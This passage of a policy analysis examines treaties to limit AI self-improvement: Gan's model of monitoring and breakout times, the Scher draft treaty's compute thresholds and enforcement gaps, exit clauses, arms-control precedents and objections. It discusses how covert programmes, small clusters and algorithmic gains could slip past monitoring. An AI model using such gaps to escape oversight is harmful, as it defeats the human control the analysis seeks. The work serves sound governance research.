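Gan changes the assumptions one at a time, so the gains in the table do not add up.

| Change to the base example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
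| A government needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader expects 55% of the control after a race, not 50% | 10.8 |
| The leader could also break out faster as its computing power grows | 12.4 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

Verified safety research helps because it makes cooperation less risky and therefore more valuable to both sides. The result for cheaper monitoring, month 31.8, is the end of the period the model covers. From then on, a secret programme would not have time to catch up before the scheduled restart.

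### How far to trust the dates

The dates depend on numbers that Gan chose. He writes that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and to strategic control, and he calls his dates conditional boundaries, not estimates of how long a treaty would last. When he replaced the assumed risks of catastrophe with the higher ones from his own simulation, cooperation could hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. At first a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather wait than restart, so its threat to restart would not deter the follower. With a much lower risk of catastrophe, cooperation lasted about three days.

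The model makes cooperation look easier than it would be by assuming that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that monitoring costs money but reveals no secrets. Gan shows that cooperation is possible, but even with enough monitoring, a race remains a stable outcome if each side expects the other to cheat.

Other simplifications make cooperation look harder. In the model, the cheating country secretly runs its whole research programme, which a real government could not hide. Research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so a covert project with a hundredth of the country's chips would do its own research at a tenth of the speed. Being overtaken during the pause also counts as a decisive loss, but in Gan's simulation the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level first.

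The direction of the result is more reliable than the dates. In every variant with a response window, the window shrinks as the pause goes on because the countries keep adding chips. This is a problem for the proposal Gan set out to test, the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which includes a five-year pause. An agreement could slow the shrinking by limiting the growth of computing power as well as its use. Governments would also have to account for better algorithms discovered in secret, which shorten the window too.

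A 32% chance of detection can deter a government that weighs risks and benefits, but it would do much less to prevent a catastrophe, because a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that success rate to 10% at the start of the pause would take about 0.19 findings a month, and each country would lose 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating. The risk of being caught also would not deter a small group that believes in its work or a laboratory that breaks the rule by accident.

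### The draft treaty and the eight chips

Scher and colleagues rely less on rival governments' calculations and more on banning what is needed to build superintelligence. Their November 2025 draft puts the United States and China on an Executive Council, where each has a veto. A technical body under the Council would run inspections. Other countries would join, and the Council could add members as needed. States would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities.

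The draft bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. The second limit is aimed at open models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. Sixteen H100s would need about seven months to reach that limit at 35% utilisation, or ten weeks on the drafters' more optimistic assumptions. Runs above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and developers could use only training methods on an approved list.

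These limits barely affect small experiments. Eight H100s can run a job of 10²¹ FLOP in four days, and that much compute is enough for about half the innovations in Barnett's study. A group with the full allowance of 16 chips could run about 175 such jobs a year without permission. Scher and colleagues suggest the technical body might have to lower the allowance to eight chips, which would still allow about 90 jobs a year. They chose 16 partly because few hobbyists own that many chips and because smaller clusters are harder to find. They also think the training possible on so few chips probably poses minimal risk, provided governments also restrict research.

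The draft therefore depends on a ban on research into better ways of training general-purpose AI, decentralised training that could escape monitoring, and more efficient AI chips. Medical AI, robotics and other specialised work could continue. Without the ban, Scher and colleagues argue, algorithms would keep improving about threefold a year, and the cluster limit would soon become ineffective. At that rate, after three years, 16 chips could do the work of 432 today.

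The treaty would only partly cover an agent that rewrites its scaffold. The approved list covers methods that change a model's weights, and the drafters' definition leaves out techniques such as prompting. The drafters want the research ban to include advances in inference, and the technical body would watch for new prompting methods that make an old model much more capable. But they designed the treaty mainly to control training. They thought it was not obvious that the models of August 2025 could do much to advance superintelligence just by running, and warned that governments would need more invasive controls once models could. METR's finding that AI use accounted for most of Anthropic's recent speed-up suggests that models may now have reached that point.

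Another weakness of the draft is that it requires prior approval to inspect a suspicious site but not to attack it. Any member can request a challenge inspection, and the host must grant access within 24 hours if the Council approves. But approval requires consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. Members need no such approval for what the draft calls protective actions, which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on chips. These are supposed to be a last resort, and the Council would review them afterwards.

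Scher and colleagues considered recommending that the world's AI chips be destroyed, which could lengthen the breakout time to a decade or more. They instead proposed keeping the chips so that existing AI services could continue, and relying on monitoring. The Council could limit how many new chips factories make each year, which would also slow Gan's clock.

They admit that governments do not have the political will for any of this, and describe a hypothetical path in six stages:

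1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips.
2. They set up secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most dangerous systems, and announce large training runs in advance.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways to check them.
4. The treaty takes effect.
5. Researchers use the time to work on safety, and governments prepare for the economic and political effects of superintelligence.
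6. Developers build superintelligence once it is safe to do so.

The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on this autumn belongs to the second stage. Neither government has made the promise on cyberattacks that the first stage calls for.

### How an agreement would end

A government is more likely to sign an agreement if it knows how it could leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares the exit clauses of earlier treaties on weapons and the environment. Most of these clauses deal only with a state that wants to leave early, and none defines the conditions under which the treaty's purpose has been achieved and the whole treaty lapses.

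The draft by Scher and colleagues has no end date. A state could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters. Finke recommends a softer agreement that would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for loosening the limits. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, because that is the fastest any developer has built a frontier data centre.

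Finke assumes that no state can switch off another's chips, so a violator would mainly risk its reputation. An easy exit makes more sense in that case, because a state that can leave legally has less reason to cheat. A legal exit also warns the other parties, which a secret programme would not. With a fixed end date, however, developers could spend the last year preparing to speed up their work as soon as the agreement expires.

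A permanent red line would avoid the question of when to loosen the limits. Finke imagines rules against specific abilities, such as autonomous self-replication, which could stay in force because they target the danger itself instead of using computing power as a stand-in. But nobody has defined such abilities in a way that developers couldn't get around.

### What weak verification did in earlier treaties

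The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a laboratory leak but could not prove it, and the treaty provided no inspectors. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

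The Biological Weapons Convention did not restrain the Soviet Union, the state that most needed restraining. It may still have discouraged less interested countries, and it kept the Soviet Union from openly threatening anyone with the weapons it had built. Neither benefit would matter much with self-improving AI. A secret biological weapon does little for an economy, but a secret AI research system could make its owner richer and stronger without anyone learning that it exists. A software project would also need far fewer people than the Soviet programme, which stayed secret for almost two decades, so it could be easier to hide.

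The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 with a strong inspectorate. By 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. States have also verifiably destroyed most of the 97 production facilities they declared, according to Scher and colleagues. The convention bans chemical weapons in any quantity, but inspectors concentrate on sites where large quantities are possible. A laboratory can make up to 100 grams a year of the most tightly controlled agents for research or medicine without declaring it.

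States still cheated. Syria joined in 2013, and international investigators later held its air force responsible for several chemical attacks. These violations came to light because people were poisoned, but self-improvement might have no visible victims until it was too late to respond. The 100-gram exemption is also safer for chemicals than a similar one would be for software, because someone who finds a better training method on eight chips can send it to a data centre with 10,000.

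Nuclear safeguards come closest to designing inspections around breakout time. The IAEA bases its checks on a "significant quantity" of material, the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb (8 kilograms for plutonium), and doesn't try to account for every gram. For material that a state could turn into a weapon quickly, it aims to detect a diversion within about a month. According to Scher and colleagues, the agency uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals and monitors over 700 facilities.

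Algorithms have no significant quantity, because a useful idea may fit in a few lines of code. The nearest equivalent is computing power, and governments could define its significant quantity as the amount needed to train a dangerous successor. But while physics fixes how much plutonium a bomb needs, better algorithms keep reducing how much computing power a given ability needs. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the threshold, and they would learn of a secret improvement only after the old threshold had become too high.

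The test ban of 1963 shows what can happen when negotiators forbid only what they can detect. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where tests were hard to detect. The treaty did much to reduce radioactive fallout, but Washington and Moscow went on testing underground for more than 25 years and kept improving their weapons. A limit on large AI training runs could similarly push developers towards smaller experiments. This would be a more serious failure because the danger in AI is progress itself, while the test ban could reduce fallout even though the arms race continued.

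### Three ways to write the rule

Negotiators could ban unapproved self-improvement at every scale, limit only large-scale loops, or have states declare a norm and publish information without accepting inspections.

| | Ban at every scale | Limit on large loops | Declared norm, no inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Everyone, including students | Operators above a computing threshold | Governments and companies that sign up |
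| What outsiders could catch | Violations at declared sites, and few others | Most violations above the threshold | Whatever insiders or incidents reveal |
| Main weakness | Many violations go unpunished | The threshold loosens as algorithms improve | Nothing happens to a state that cheats |
| Closest precedent | Chemical Weapons Convention | The 1963 test ban | Biological Weapons Convention |

A ban at every scale gives the police and courts a law to enforce against small groups. If a member reports the others, officers can get a warrant only if the group has broken a law. Developers also gain nothing by splitting a self-improvement loop into small pieces. But prosecutors could not pursue every student whose agent tunes its own model, so they would have to choose whom to charge, and governments could use that discretion against people they dislike. People who would otherwise keep the rule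 may also lose respect for it if many others openly ignore it.

A limit on large loops would be within inspectors' ability to check. It affects far fewer people and leaves universities and small companies alone. But it covers the most dangerous projects only if automated research turns out to need large clusters. The parties would have to lower the threshold every year or so as algorithms improve, and each reduction would cover more people, who would object.

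A declared norm is the easiest kind of agreement to reach. The current US administration rejects international control of AI, but it has accepted a voluntary accord with American companies and a channel with Beijing. Under a norm, governments could settle definitions, share tests and report incidents now, without waiting for better monitoring hardware. The Soviet case shows that such a promise does little to stop a government that has decided to break it. Companies under pressure to keep up with competitors would also have an incentive to interpret the norm loosely.

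The Chemical Weapons Convention combines two of these approaches by banning chemical weapons at every scale but requiring routine inspections only where quantities are large. The same combination would suit an agreement on AI self-improvement. Inspectors would concentrate on large clusters and declared laboratories, while the wider ban would let national police act on tips about small groups. A declared norm could come first and provide the definitions. This design would still not find a discreet group with eight chips.

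### The case for having no limit

Some opponents, including people who expect great benefits from faster research, would reject even a perfectly verified limit. Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty they propose would give up useful AI, impose costs on industry and end America's lead. If self-improving AI could find cures for common diseases years earlier, delaying it would mean deaths that those cures could have prevented. Supporters answer that the world could recover from a delay but not from human extinction. That argument is strong if the risk of extinction is anywhere near the 10% that many experts estimate, and much weaker if it is one in a million.

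Opponents also fear that only careful countries would obey. Gan's results partly support them. In his simulation of a follower that keeps racing, capping the leader's monthly risk raises the worldwide probability of catastrophe from 80% to 97%, because the cap slows the leader at the most dangerous stage and the follower catches up. The numbers are illustrative, and the result applies to a country that restrains itself alone, but a treaty that one side secretly breaks leaves the other side in much the same position.

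An open society has more reason to worry that the other side is cheating in secret. An American laboratory that broke the rule would have to hide it from employees, journalists and Congress, whereas a Chinese one would face less scrutiny at home. An agreement that relied mainly on whistleblowers would therefore be more likely to catch American violations than Chinese ones. Governments could reduce this imbalance by relying on evidence about equally available in both countries, such as chip counts and satellite images, but that evidence reveals only large projects.

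Others object to the power that enforcement would give governments. Governments would gather the chips in monitored facilities and keep track of the researchers, and two governments would hold a veto over how everyone else may use AI. Scher and colleagues accept that this creates some risk of authoritarianism, but reply that a race could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence, with little public oversight.

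Finally, a limit could slow the research that might make AI safe. Companies already use models to monitor their agents and look for flaws, and some researchers hope that AI can solve the problem of keeping more capable AI under control. Anyone who expects this to work would want AI self-improvement to continue, with safeguards. Scher and colleagues call relying on it an irresponsible gamble, because early systems may not be good enough to solve the problem and systems that are good enough may already be too dangerous to trust with it.
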